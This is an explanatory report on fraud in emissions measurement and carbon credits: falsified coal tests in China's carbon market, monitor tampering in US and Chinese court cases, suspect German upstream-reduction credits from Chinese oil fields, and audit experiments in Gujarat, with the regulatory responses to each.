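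SinoCarbon responded the same day, blaming pandemic quarantine rules and clients who had supplied forged documents. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* adds that the firm admitted its errors and listed steps to correct them. Quarantine may explain why nobody visited a plant, but not why people signed for work that others had done. The other three firms did not respond to S&P Global's questions.

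Under verification guidelines from 2021, provincial governments organise the checks and hire outside firms to do them. The usual conflict of interest, in which a plant picks and pays its own verifier, is therefore a poor explanation here. Public money removed one reason for verifiers to be lenient, but until the 31 teams arrived, a verifier who skipped the work ran little risk.

### Monthly samples and larger fines

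The new rules came within days of the naming. According to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's explanation, *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读*, plants have had to use an accredited laboratory for coal tests since April 2022. They must upload its report and their fuel records to a national platform within 40 days of the end of each month, which makes it much harder to fabricate missing tests a year later.

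Each report must also give the heat value, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture of the same sample, so that officials can look for inconsistencies. Carbon content rises almost linearly with heat value, so an invented carbon figure tends to stand out. *融合数据驱动与启发式算法的煤元素碳含量校验* describes a machine-learning model that predicts carbon from a coal's other properties, with an average error of 1.68% on Chinese standard samples. An error of that size is about 34,000 tonnes of CO2 for the example plant, so the model would probably flag the false test in the table. It would not flag a bag of the wrong coal, because the properties of that coal are consistent with one another. An inspector can catch that only by comparing the laboratory's heat value with the plant's daily readings for the coal entering the boiler.

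In June 2022 the ministry also lowered the default to 0.03085. This cuts the example plant's overstatement from 404,000 tonnes to 207,000, so the plant gains less from a test, whether honest or faked. The new default is only 2% above the value for the Henan company's high-ash coal, so a plant that burns such coal has little left to gain by testing.

Early penalties were small. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* lists provincial sanctions after the first round, including a 20,000 yuan fine for a company in Anhui, enough to buy about 417 allowances at the opening price. In August 2023, China's highest court and prosecutors' office ruled that firms responsible for faking carbon data can be guilty of the crime of providing false documents, according to CGTN's *China's carbon market forbids data fraud, says official*.

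A national regulation that followed in May 2024 allows fines of five to ten times the illegal gain, both for plants that falsify their data and for laboratories. If regulators count the allowances a plant avoided buying as a gain, the plant's fine for the false test in the table would be 26 to 52 million yuan. A laboratory gains only its fee, so its fine stays small unless prosecutors bring charges.

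An amendment of August 2026 fines plants that don't hand in enough allowances. They pay 1 to 5 million yuan immediately and, if they miss a second deadline, five to ten times the market price of each missing allowance, according to 第一财经研究院 (2026), the research institute of the business news group Yicai. The fines should improve compliance. S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022) reports that more than 100 companies failed to meet their obligations in the first round. But the fines also make an honest shortage more expensive, which gives plants another reason to report a false surplus.

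### Whether the data have improved

Officials think emission data have improved, and the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* (2024) has a chapter entitled "Improvement in emission data quality". Outside opinion is more cautious. When detailed reporting and auditing guidelines took effect in 2023, analysts interviewed by Xue for the South China Morning Post expected them to help the market greatly. IEEFA, an energy finance think tank, considers the reforms on track but wants stronger enforcement and more transparency. *《温室气体排放核算要求 火力发电企业》团体标准编制说明* (2025), which explains a draft industry standard for power plants, still described unclear boundaries and large errors in default values in November 2025. It argued for real-time monitoring, which gave its drafters a reason to stress the faults of the existing method. None of these assessments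 measures how far reported emissions are from true ones.

Chongqing has published the results of its monthly checks on 32 companies with power plants. District officials check that the paperwork is complete, then a city centre reviews the content. For January and February 2024, the districts found one problem and the city centre found 75, at 19 of the companies, according to 重庆市生态环境局's *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. Most of the problems were supporting documents that were missing or didn't match the figures.

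In *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, the Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau (重庆市生态环境局) reports that the city centre found 286 problems in the whole of 2024 and returned submissions 203 times, including 14 times each for two companies. If the two notices count problems in the same way, the rate fell from about 38 a month to 21, so the paperwork improved. However, the reviewers were comparing documents with other documents, which would not detect forgeries made carefully enough to match.

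Chen and Li cite research on the older local markets in Beijing and Hubei, where better reporting narrowed the gap between companies' own figures and the verified ones. This is encouraging only if the verifiers were doing their job, because a verifier that signs whatever it receives also leaves no gap.

The laboratory frauds that Anhui and Chongqing publicised in 2026 concern air and water pollution rather than carbon, but the methods resemble those used to falsify coal tests. A Chongqing company issued 167 false reports between 2021 and 2023, according to *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026) on the news site ifeng (凤凰网). Its staff had visited every site, so the reports looked merely careless. Investigators compared the sampling records with motorway checkpoint records, factory gate logs and the suspects' phones. Prosecutors concluded that a report with a deliberately false sampling time is a false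 document even if somebody took a sample, and three people were convicted. The same reasoning would apply to the altered dates on the coal tests.

A case in Anhui is more worrying for the carbon rules, because they rely on an accredited laboratory's stamp on a scanned report. According to 凤凰网's *安徽省生态环境厅发布2026年第二批生态环境执法典型案例* (2026), a testing firm there closed in April 2024 and gave up its accreditation in May, but kept issuing reports until July, some on another company's template. Investigators count 154 false reports since late 2023, which earned the firm about 420,000 yuan, or roughly 2,700 yuan each. At that price, a year of false monthly tests would cost a power plant about 33,000 yuan and could save it millions. The police are still investigating.

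In September 2026 the ministry, the police, the market regulator and the two top judicial bodies issued a joint notice against such firms. It calls for AI tools that flag abnormal data, rewards for informants, and action against clients as well as laboratories, according to 高's report for the Xinhua news agency, *五部门印发通知严惩生态环境技术服务机构弄虚作假* (2026).

### How much of the blame belongs to the default

A plant that had kept no coal from 2019 could not honestly avoid the default. In the example, it would have paid for 404,000 tonnes that it never emitted. If it had filled its sample bags with ordinary coal from the yard, the false report might have been more accurate than the default. The default therefore probably pushed some plants into fraud, particularly those that had been careless about samples when a missing test carried no penalty.

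The default value for carbon content made that figure the most profitable one to falsify, but it can't fully explain the fraud. The ministry also found false figures for coal burned, heat supplied and electricity purchased, which the default doesn't affect. A plant that can choose its own sample also has no reason to stop at the true value, and the step from 0.0280 to 0.0265 in the table saves it the same amount under any default. In all these cases, plants could falsify figures safely because nobody compared the reports with the laboratory's delivery records or asked to see the remaining coal.

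Applying the punitive default retroactively was an avoidable mistake. The regulator could have set a milder default for 2019 and 2020 and introduced the punitive one once plants had to submit tests every month. That would have kept the incentive to test without requiring tests of coal that no longer existed.

China was more careful when it added steel, cement and aluminium to the market. For 2024, their first year, each plant received allowances equal to its verified emissions, so underreporting saved it no money, and plants could practise reporting before money depended on the result. *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026), a review of the market's first quarter, calls 2026 the first year in which the new sectors face real obligations. The incentive to falsify tests is also larger than it was for the power plants in 2021. Allowances traded at about 98 yuan in August 2026, and at that price the false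 test in the table is worth 10.7 million yuan more than the genuine one.

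## Tampering with continuous emissions monitors in smokestacks

A plant that measures CO2 in its smokestack with a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) doesn't need to test its coal. The system records emissions automatically every hour, but employees or contractors still have to calibrate it, and court records from the United States and China describe how some of them made it read low.

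### From stack gas to tonnes

In one common type of CEMS, a probe in the stack continuously draws off a little gas, and a pump sends it to an analyser in a shelter nearby. The analyser reads the concentration of a gas such as CO2 or sulphur dioxide (SO2), while a separate meter measures how much gas is moving up the stack. A computer averages the readings for each hour and calculates

mass = concentration × flow × time

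Suppose 2 million cubic metres of gas leave a coal unit's stack each hour, and 12% of it is CO2. At 1.96 kilograms per cubic metre, the unit emits 470 tonnes of CO2 an hour, or 3.29 million tonnes in a year of 7,000 operating hours. If the analyser reads 11.5% instead of 12%, the reported annual total falls by 137,000 tonnes, worth $2.9 million at the average carbon price of about $21. If the flow meter also reads 4% low, the shortfall reaches 263,000 tonnes.

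A calibration error shifts every hourly reading in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over a year as random errors mostly would. It is also hard to see in the data, since 11.5% is an ordinary reading for a coal plant.

### The American safeguards

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its rules for stack monitors, known as Part 75, in 1993 for a market in SO2 allowances designed to reduce acid rain. Later trading programmes have also adopted them, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* (2025). One is the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in a group of eastern states. It receives the plants' figures automatically from EPA's database. A market for particulate pollution in the Indian city of Surat also uses stack monitors, whereas China's carbon market still calculates emissions from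 the coal burned.

EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that coal-fired units generally need continuous emissions monitors, while units that burn oil or gas may calculate their CO2 from fuel, and most do. The accuracy of the monitors therefore matters for the CO2 figures in EPA's database mainly at coal plants.

Part 75 requires a thorough set of checks on emissions monitors. Every day, the analyser must measure bottled gases of known concentration, and every quarter it must measure three of them, spread across its range. Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas with a separate reference method while the plant is running and compare their results with the monitor's. A plant whose monitor comes within 7.5% of the reference needs this test only once a year. Software also compares the flow of gas with the plant's output each quarter, because a flow meter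 that has drifted low will show too little gas per megawatt. EPA staff also carry out desk audits, and EPA (2023) supplies template emails for contacting a plant and asking follow-up questions.

A CO2 analyser passes the daily test if it reads within one percentage point of the concentration in the bottled gas, and the quarterly test if it reads within 5% of the true value. The reference test allows a difference of 10%. In the example above, a constant error of just under 5%, or about 165,000 tonnes a year, could pass all three. For SO2, nitrogen oxides (NOx) and flow, Part 75 corrects most of this error by requiring the plant to scale up its later readings if a monitor reads consistently lower than the reference method. This adjustment does not cover CO2 concentration, presumably because EPA wrote the rule for a sulphur market.

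Plants must also report a figure for every hour in which a monitor isn't working. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the current text of the rules, sets out what an SO2 monitor's owner has to report:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
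| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | The same |

The same steps apply to CO2 concentration. The share in the first column normally covers the last 8,760 operating hours, so a plant that runs continuously for a year falls below 95% if it has three weeks of gaps. Like China's default for untested coal, these values make missing measurements expensive, but here the cost starts near zero and rises as the gaps accumulate, so a plant whose analyser breaks down for a day has no reason to invent a reading.

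An operator might still prefer a gap in the data if real emissions were higher than the substitute value, for instance because the scrubber that removes SO2 had failed. Plants with such equipment must therefore either document that it was working during the gap or report the maximum.

### Berkshire Power

Staff at the Berkshire plant, a natural gas power plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, falsified its emissions data for more than two years while the plant passed its required daily calibrations and annual reference tests. The plant's owner, Berkshire Power Company, and its manager, Power Plant Management Services, pleaded guilty in May 2016, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering*.

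According to the charges in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), from early 2009 staff regularly set the oxygen monitor about half a percentage point too low and the NOx monitor about 0.5 parts per million too low, on the general manager's instructions. The system uses the oxygen reading to correct for air that dilutes the exhaust, so a lower reading makes the exhaust look less diluted and reduces the corrected NOx figure. The rules allowed staff to adjust a monitor only towards the known value of the bottled gas used in the daily test, but an adjustment this small in the wrong direction did not set off a warning in that test.

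In July 2009, shortly before the annual test, a technician set the monitors back to the correct values. An outside company then tested the monitors under state supervision and found them accurate. Shortly afterwards the technician lowered the readings again, and the same thing happened in the summer of 2010. By then the plant's pollution controls were deteriorating, and staff had lowered the oxygen reading by a further 0.2 points. An adjustment that large would have triggered a warning, so at various times they removed the excess for the daily test and put it back afterwards.

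The companies wanted to avoid shutting the plant for repairs. Until June 2010, it could earn up to $26 million a year just for being available to supply the grid. In March 2017, the two companies had to pay a total of $7.25 million for the tampering and for lying to the grid operator about the plant's availability, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper* (2017). The office's *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper* (2017) reports that the technician received one year of probation and the operations manager received 30 months of probation.

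None of the tests in Part 75 exposed the scheme. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016) credits Wood Group, the contractor whose employees had done the tampering, with leading the disclosure to regulators. The reference test is the strictest check, but the plant arranges it, normally with three weeks' required notice to regulators, so it always knows when the testers are coming. An unannounced visit with a bottle of reference gas would probably have caught the larger adjustments.

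Even an accurate monitor misses gas that bypasses it. Erie Coke, which ran a coke plant in Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Erie Coke Corporation Pleads Guilty to Air Emissions Violations* (2025), employees had removed caps from heating flues on top of the ovens, so that gases escaped into the air without passing through the monitoring system. Tampering can also occur when the regulator owns the instrument. In a wastewater case reported by The Washington Times (2026), a former plant manager in Nashville admitted bypassing treatment, and court filings described plant employees tampering with a sampling device that the city had installed.

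### The Tangshan steel mills

In March 2021, after two weeks of heavy smog in northern China, a surprise central government inspection found four plants breaking the rules in Tangshan, the country's main steelmaking centre, according to *China's steel city Tangshan vows to crack down on pollution*. The local court statement translated in *China Jails 50 Steel Mill Executives As Environmental Crackdown Intensifies* (2022) names four companies that interfered with their automatic monitors and falsified the data while releasing large amounts of SO2 and NOx. Courts sentenced 47 mill officials to between six and 18 months in prison, according to The Star's *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data* (2022).

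Outside monitoring firms took part in the falsification at two of the mills. Caixin Global's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021) reports that a senior employee of Tangshan Songting allegedly asked Zhao, an employee of the monitoring company, to have the data falsified. Zhao passed the job to a colleague, then asked the mill for a monthly fee to keep quiet and received 200,000 yuan in two months. Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data* reports that Jinma Steel also worked with an outside monitoring company to fabricate data.

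Older cases show that a regulator can learn little from the data feed alone. Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *MEP investigates into environmental monitoring data fraud* (2015) lists a cement plant in Nanjing that met every limit according to the regulator's online platform. Inspectors went there only because the public had complained about its emissions. In another listed case, the city of Xinyang fined a company 60,000 yuan for excessive emissions and 30,000 yuan for tampering with its monitor, and police detained two people for ten days.

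Penalties have since become harsher, as the sentences in Tangshan show. China Development Brief's *First environmental pollution criminal case cracked down in Beijing* reports that the crime of polluting the environment carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the consequences are particularly serious.

Inspectors still tend to discover tampering by visiting plants. The Chongqing testing firm with the 167 false reports took its measurements by hand rather than with a CEMS. 凤凰网 reports that the case began in June 2023, when inspectors at a client's chemical plant found that the firm had changed the time shown on its monitoring equipment. Inspectors can't visit every plant, so researchers have looked for false readings remotely.

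### Comparing the monitors with a satellite

On 1 July 2014, the limit on SO2 in the stack gas of China's existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", the polluted and populous areas mainly around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examined whether the fall in SO2 that plants reported also appeared in readings from a NASA satellite instrument, which the plants could not manipulate.

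They collected hourly CEMS data from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. For the satellite, they averaged the SO2 within 35 km of each plant. Most Chinese plants have neighbours, so the comparison uses only 35 plants that made up at least half of the coal power capacity in their circle. For each data source, Karplus and colleagues then estimated

log(SO2) = α × (1 from July 2014, otherwise 0) + average for that plant and year + usual effect of the calendar month

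with added controls for weather and missing readings in the satellite version. Since every plant has its own average for each year, α depends on the two halves of 2014. It measures how far SO2 fell between them, beyond the usual seasonal change. Converted from logarithms to ordinary percentages, the results are:

| Isolated plants | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change according to monitors | Change according to satellite |
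|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | 0% |
| All 35 | | −31% | −17% |

Outside the key regions, the two sources broadly agree. The satellite should show a smaller fall, because it also picks up SO2 from neighbours. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants that made up at least 70% of the capacity in their circle, both sources showed a fall of about a quarter. In the key regions, where the limit was hardest to meet, the monitors showed the largest fall and the satellite showed none.

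Gaps in the data also look suspicious. When plants reported that their pollution controls weren't working properly, their data were missing for an average of 19 days. After the deadline, plants in key regions reported much better compliance following such a gap than before it, while little changed elsewhere. Part 75 would have required plants to fill gaps that long with values near the top of their recent range or higher, so they would have gained much less from leaving data out.

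Karplus and colleagues consider manipulation plausible but far from universal. They point out that the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, as in Xinyang. But just after the deadline, plants in key regions reported exceeding the new limit in about half of all hours, which they would have been unlikely to do if they could freely set their own readings.

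Several innocent explanations remain. A plant may have shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitor, so the readings were accurate but didn't cover all of its emissions. China's monitors also published concentrations rather than total emissions, so a plant could report cleaner gas while emitting more of it. This can't explain the whole difference, because a plant would have to emit two-thirds more gas to keep total SO2 constant after a 40% fall in concentration. Nearby factories could have increased their emissions. Their monitors show no significant change, but this evidence is weakened by its reliance on the same kind of monitor as the one under suspicion.

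Chance is a more serious possibility. The key-region result uses 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants. The 95% confidence interval for the change in monitor readings runs from a 62% fall to a 4% fall, and the interval for the satellite readings runs from a 17% fall to a 22% rise. These ranges overlap, so the true changes could be similar. The study gives regulators a stronger reason to inspect plants in the key regions than to conclude that those plants cheated.

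Other research has since used monitor data from the whole country, mostly to estimate emissions rather than to test the monitors. *Benefits of current and future policies on emissions of China's coal-fired power* puts the sector's 2015 SO2 emissions at 1.32 million tonnes, 75% below an earlier estimate. Its figures for NOx and particulates are 63% and 76% lower. The study attributes its low emission rates to pollution controls that earlier work may not have fully recognised. That is plausible, but the estimates are based on the plants' own readings and can't confirm that those readings are accurate. If some plants understated their SO2 emissions, the new total is too low.

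### From sulphur to carbon

The court cases and the satellite comparison concern SO2, NOx and other local pollutants. None of them shows that a plant has falsified a CO2 monitor, and a large fraud would be harder to hide with CO2. A scrubber can remove most of the SO2 from stack gas, so a plant that reports a sudden 40% fall in SO2 may have switched its scrubber on. An ordinary coal plant has no comparable equipment for CO2, so if it reported 40% less CO2 while generating the same amount of electricity, anyone comparing the two figures would notice.

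Tampering that lowers one reported emission can raise another. Part 75 lets a plant calculate its CO2 concentration from an oxygen monitor's readings, because burning fuel uses up oxygen and produces CO2. At such a plant, setting the oxygen monitor to read low, as Berkshire's staff did, would reduce the reported NOx but increase the reported CO2.

In a carbon market, even the cleanest plant gains from a lower reading, whereas a plant comfortably below a concentration limit does not. A 5% understatement would save the example plant about $3.5 million a year and could pass EPA's quarterly comparison of gas flow with output, which allows deviations of at least 10%. A satellite comparison like the Chinese one would not reveal an error of this size, because CO2 is much harder than SO2 to detect from space.

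A regulator could instead collect both stack readings and coal records and compare them. Both contain errors, so they would not match exactly, but a persistent gap would be a reason to inspect the plant. A plant could understate its emissions without creating a gap only by falsifying both by the same amount.

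## German fuel-industry credits for suspect projects in China

Germany's environment agency approved credits for dozens of projects at Chinese oil fields, but came to suspect that many were older than their developers claimed. Prosecutors began investigating whether some existed at all, which was never in doubt for the power stations and steel mills with tampered monitors.

### Credits from the oil field

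German law requires companies that sell petrol and diesel to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuels by a set percentage, for example by adding biofuel. In 2020 the government also let them use upstream emission reduction (UER) credits, each representing a tonne of CO2e saved before the crude oil reached a refinery. These credits could cover at most 1.2 percentage points of the required cut, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (2024), a written government answer to members of parliament.

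Oil wells also bring up gas, which operators burn in a flare where collecting it is unprofitable. A typical UER project would replace the flare with equipment to capture the gas. S&P Global's *Germany suspends UER certificates from eight Chinese projects* (2024) explains that projects had to be newly built and bring additional emission reductions.

Before a project could earn credits, a private validator examined its plan and a private verifier later examined its results. Until 2024 one firm could do both jobs. The German Environment Agency based its approval on these firms' reports and did not inspect the sites. After approval, the developer could issue credits up to the number in the verification report. The agency's president, Dirk Messner, told the broadcaster DW that three employees dealt with the projects and could not review them all (*How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit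 scam*, 2024). There were 75 projects worldwide, 66 of them in China.

By November 2024 the agency had released 6.88 million credits, and fuel companies had used 6.60 million (96%) of them, according to the German Bundestag's *Mutmaßlicher Betrug bei Fake-Klimaprojekten in China* (2024).

### Tip-offs and a photograph from 2019

In late August 2023 an anonymous informant contacted the agency about one project. Staff checked satellite images, established that the project had started earlier than the rules allowed, and cancelled its credits. In October a company in the market alleged "inconsistencies" in several other projects, but gave no specifics until mid-December.

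At the end of January 2024, the agency passed a longer list of allegations to the environment ministry. The government told the Bundestag that informants questioned whether some projects existed, whether their coordinates, permits and monitoring reports were genuine, and whether anyone else had already counted the same reductions. The informants also doubted that auditors could have visited sites during the early pandemic lockdowns.

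The public broadcasters DW and ZDF compared hundreds of audit reports with satellite images. Their clearest example is a project in Xinjiang that was supposed to cut emissions by more than 120,000 tonnes by collecting gas at an oil field. According to the project documents, construction started in September 2020, but a satellite image from March 2019 already shows truck tracks at the loading point, a safety flare and the gas tanks that the documents described as new.

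If the equipment was already collecting the gas in 2019, the reduction was not additional. A project that presents an old plant as new should earn no credits, just like one whose plant doesn't exist, however accurately its meters record the volume.

Most of the published evidence concerns existing plants that were submitted as new ones. DW identified at least 16 projects that it considered fraudulent "in all likelihood", and almost all were of this kind. There is less evidence of plants that did not exist. In the preamble to their questions in Deutscher Bundestag's *Einfluss der Mineralölwirtschaft auf das Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz, nukleare Sicherheit* (2024), members of the Left party's group wrote that some projects existed only on paper. Citing ZDF, they added that a Chinese company had been named as the operator of some plants without its knowledge. In its answer, the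 government neither confirmed nor disputed this.

The German biofuel producer Verbio bought the rights to the Xinjiang credits in 2023 and resold them. Stefan Schreiber, a member of its board, told DW that the documents "looked wonderful" and that he now believed the project was part of a large fraud. Verbio has reasons to give this account, since it resold the credits and its biofuels compete with them, but the 2019 image doesn't depend on Verbio's word.

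### What the agency established

The agency began site visits in May 2024 and hired the law firm Dentons, which worked with a partner firm in China. Clean Energy Wire reported that the agency also wanted a joint mission with the Chinese authorities, which would have needed China's approval. By November the Chinese government had given Germany no official information about which companies were running projects that broke the rules.

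In September 2024 the agency announced its first large set of results in the German Environment Agency's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*. Together with the figures it gave parliament that autumn, they show how few of the suspicions had led to a formal finding:

| Projects | Number | Position in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under suspicion | 45, all in China | Agency still checking whether they met the rules |
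| Asked to allow a site visit | 21 | Five agreed without restrictions |
| Applications for 2023 credits withdrawn | 7 (159,574 tonnes) | Developers gave up before the agency decided |
| Application for 2023 credits refused | 1 (55,225 tonnes) | Agency found that the project had started too early |
| Being reversed | About a third of the 45 | Agency trying to undo the projects and cancel their credits |

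Newer and sharper satellite images had raised questions about the starting dates of the projects in the seven withdrawn applications. The agency also found implausible technical data and developers with little control over their own projects. When it announced site visits, the developers did not make them possible and withdrew their applications. The withdrawals kept the credits off the market, but the agency never had to prove its case.

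The refusal does not prove that the eight projects "did not reduce" the promised 215,000 tonnes, although S&P Global's summary states this and some headlines implied it. The agency had found that one project broke the rule on starting dates, but a project can break that rule by a few weeks and still save gas that would otherwise have burned. Nobody has published a measurement of what the other seven saved.

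Messner regarded a refusal to allow a visit as a very strong sign that developers either would not meet their obligations or lacked the control over the site that the rules required. Developers may have more innocent reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of an oil field in Xinjiang, including the wishes of the Chinese authorities. But a developer who can't admit inspectors still fails to meet the German rules, so the agency had grounds to consider withdrawing approval without first proving fraud.

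At a press conference in mid-September, Messner spoke of a "very strong suspicion of fraud" and said that the agency aimed to reverse all 45 projects, according to Table.Media's *Fraud in China* (2024).

### The criminal investigation

Table.Media's *CO2 certificates* (2024) reports that police searched companies in Kerpen, Cologne and Langenbach in July 2024 and seized documents. Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of verification firms for joint commercial fraud, suspecting them of deceiving the agency about whether projects existed or were eligible. The state had therefore missed the chance to keep deposits that the developers had paid as security.

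The three firms were Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert and TÜV Rheinland. Verico told DW that it had no reason to doubt its audits or its auditors. Müller-BBM Cert said it was sure that none of its employees had committed a crime. TÜV Rheinland, which had audited two of the projects that DW considered fraudulent, said it was investigating and would share its results with the authorities first.

DW found that almost all the suspicious projects seemed to have close links to one consultancy, Beijing Karbon, although different companies had submitted them. Insiders in the Chinese carbon market had written to the agency accusing the auditors of having "colluded with Beijing Karbon". The consultancy did not answer DW's questions. Shell, Exxon, Total and BP were among the companies that invested in UER credits, but buying a false credit is not evidence that the buyer knew it was false.

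The satellite images don't show whether the verifiers were deceived by forged documents, careless or complicit. A fraud conviction would require proof of intent, which a photograph of gas tanks can't provide. When DW published its report in December 2024, the investigation was still open, and DW mentioned no charges. Prosecutors may have brought charges or dropped the case in the two years since.

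Estimates of the money involved also vary. ZDF put the suspect projects at more than €600 million in mid-2024 and later reported €1.125 billion, which it attributed to the prosecutors. The larger figure would require an average price of about €164 per credit, even if all 6.88 million credits had been false. The government rejects any estimate that multiplies suspect credits by their market price, partly because the agency had not yet issued many of them or could still reclaim them.

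### Why the verifiers' reports were not enough

An honest verifier visiting the Xinjiang site in 2021 would have found the tanks in place, gas flowing and meter readings that matched the monitoring report. Some of the equipment might have looked worn, but if the invoices and permits gave 2020 as the construction date, the verifier would have had little reason to suspect that the plant was older. To find out, the verifier would have needed evidence from before the claimed start that the developer had not supplied, such as an image from March 2019. An image from 2021 would look the same whether the plant was one year old or ten.

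The satellite image can't show who controls the plant, whether the operator has agreed to the project or how much gas passes through the pipes. The agency concluded that satellite images and paper reviews are often not enough to prove abuse. An inspector on site can open a valve, read a serial number and ask the operator whether it has heard of the developer. Asking the same questions on paper, or in a remote audit like those in Myanmar, is much less useful because the developer can influence the documents and who answers.

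The division of work between validator and verifier also gave errors a good chance of going uncorrected. The validator was supposed to check that the project was new. If the same firm later returned as verifier and found that the tanks were old, reporting this would have meant admitting that its earlier report was wrong. A different firm would not have had that reason to keep quiet, but it might still have relied on the first report.

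Müller-BBM Cert and Verico audited most of the projects. Suppose that 20 developers hire the same verifier, and one consultancy has arranged all 20 projects. If the verifier rejects one project, the consultancy could take the other 19 elsewhere. This pressure is hard to see because the verifier appears to have 20 separate clients, none important enough to threaten its independence. There is no proof that such pressure affected the German audits, but an official who looked at one file at a time could not have detected it from the developers' ownership.

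The same consultancy and auditors kept recurring, a pattern visible only when projects were compared. Axel Michaelowa, an expert on carbon trading at the University of Zurich, told DW that this "should have immediately set off alarm bells". Only the agency received every file, but it had three people for 75 projects, and a rule let it rely on accredited firms. Accreditation gave it a reason to trust those firms in general, but was not evidence that a particular gas tank was new.

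The first warnings came from the market instead. A fuel company that bought a UER credit needed less biofuel to meet its quota, so false credits could take business from suppliers of biofuel and other compliance options, giving them a commercial reason to complain. That interest was also a reason to check their complaints, and the agency spent months asking its informants for written evidence and more precise details.

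### Closing the scheme and recovering credits

In mid-January 2024 the agency proposed fixes to the scheme. One firm would have to validate a project and a different firm verify it. At least two people would carry out each site check, and at least one of them would change between checks. The agency would also be able to freeze a developer's account quickly if it doubted that the project qualified.

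The ministry adopted all of this, but at the end of the same month it also decided to close the scheme. The amended rules took effect in June, and the agency accepted no new projects after 1 July 2024. Existing projects could earn credits until 1 September 2025 at the latest. The stricter checks applied only while the scheme was winding down, so there was little time to see whether they worked. The agency also opened proceedings against three auditors, whom it could suspend if it found them unreliable.

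Recovering credits is harder than refusing to release them. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag that the agency could still act on credits for 3.93 million tonnes from the 45 suspect projects. The agency had never released 1.29 million of these, but developers had already received the other 2.64 million, which were for 2022 and 2023. If a false credit is no longer in the developer's account, the agency can demand a valid one from another project and cancel that instead. But only about 275,000 of all the credits released under the scheme were still unused, so developers could have replaced only a small part of the 2.64 million with existing credits.

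If a developer doesn't provide replacements, the agency can keep the developer's deposit. Until December 2023 the agency calculated deposits from the market value that developers expected, with a minimum of €15 a tonne. Most developers gave considerably higher values. In January 2024 the agency raised the minimum to €100, after market research it had begun before the first tip-off. By November 2024 it had not kept any deposits, because it had not yet completed the legal steps for any of them.

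Fuel companies that have already used false credits have stronger protection. To take back the reduction counted towards a company's quota, the authorities would generally have to prove that the company knew the credits were unlawful or, under German administrative law, that it was grossly negligent in not knowing. An oil company that relied on an accredited verifier's report has an obvious defence on both points.

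The government argues that neither taxpayers nor motorists lost money, since fuel companies paid for the projects and would otherwise have had to meet the quota in another way. That may be true, but a credit for a plant that was already running did not reduce emissions, while other ways of meeting the quota, such as adding more biofuel, might have.

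## Changing who pays the auditor: experiments in Gujarat

An experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to comparing what the same audit firms report when they are and aren't paid by the businesses they audit. Nobody can rerun the audits of Germany's fuel credits, where the developers paid the auditors, to make that comparison. A later experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when plants have to pay for every kilogram of pollution that their monitors record.

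### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required many of the state's more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, although the court added some safeguards. For example, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports.

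*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

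The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them carried on as before. The researchers had randomly selected the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
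- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how well its readings matched the repeat readings.

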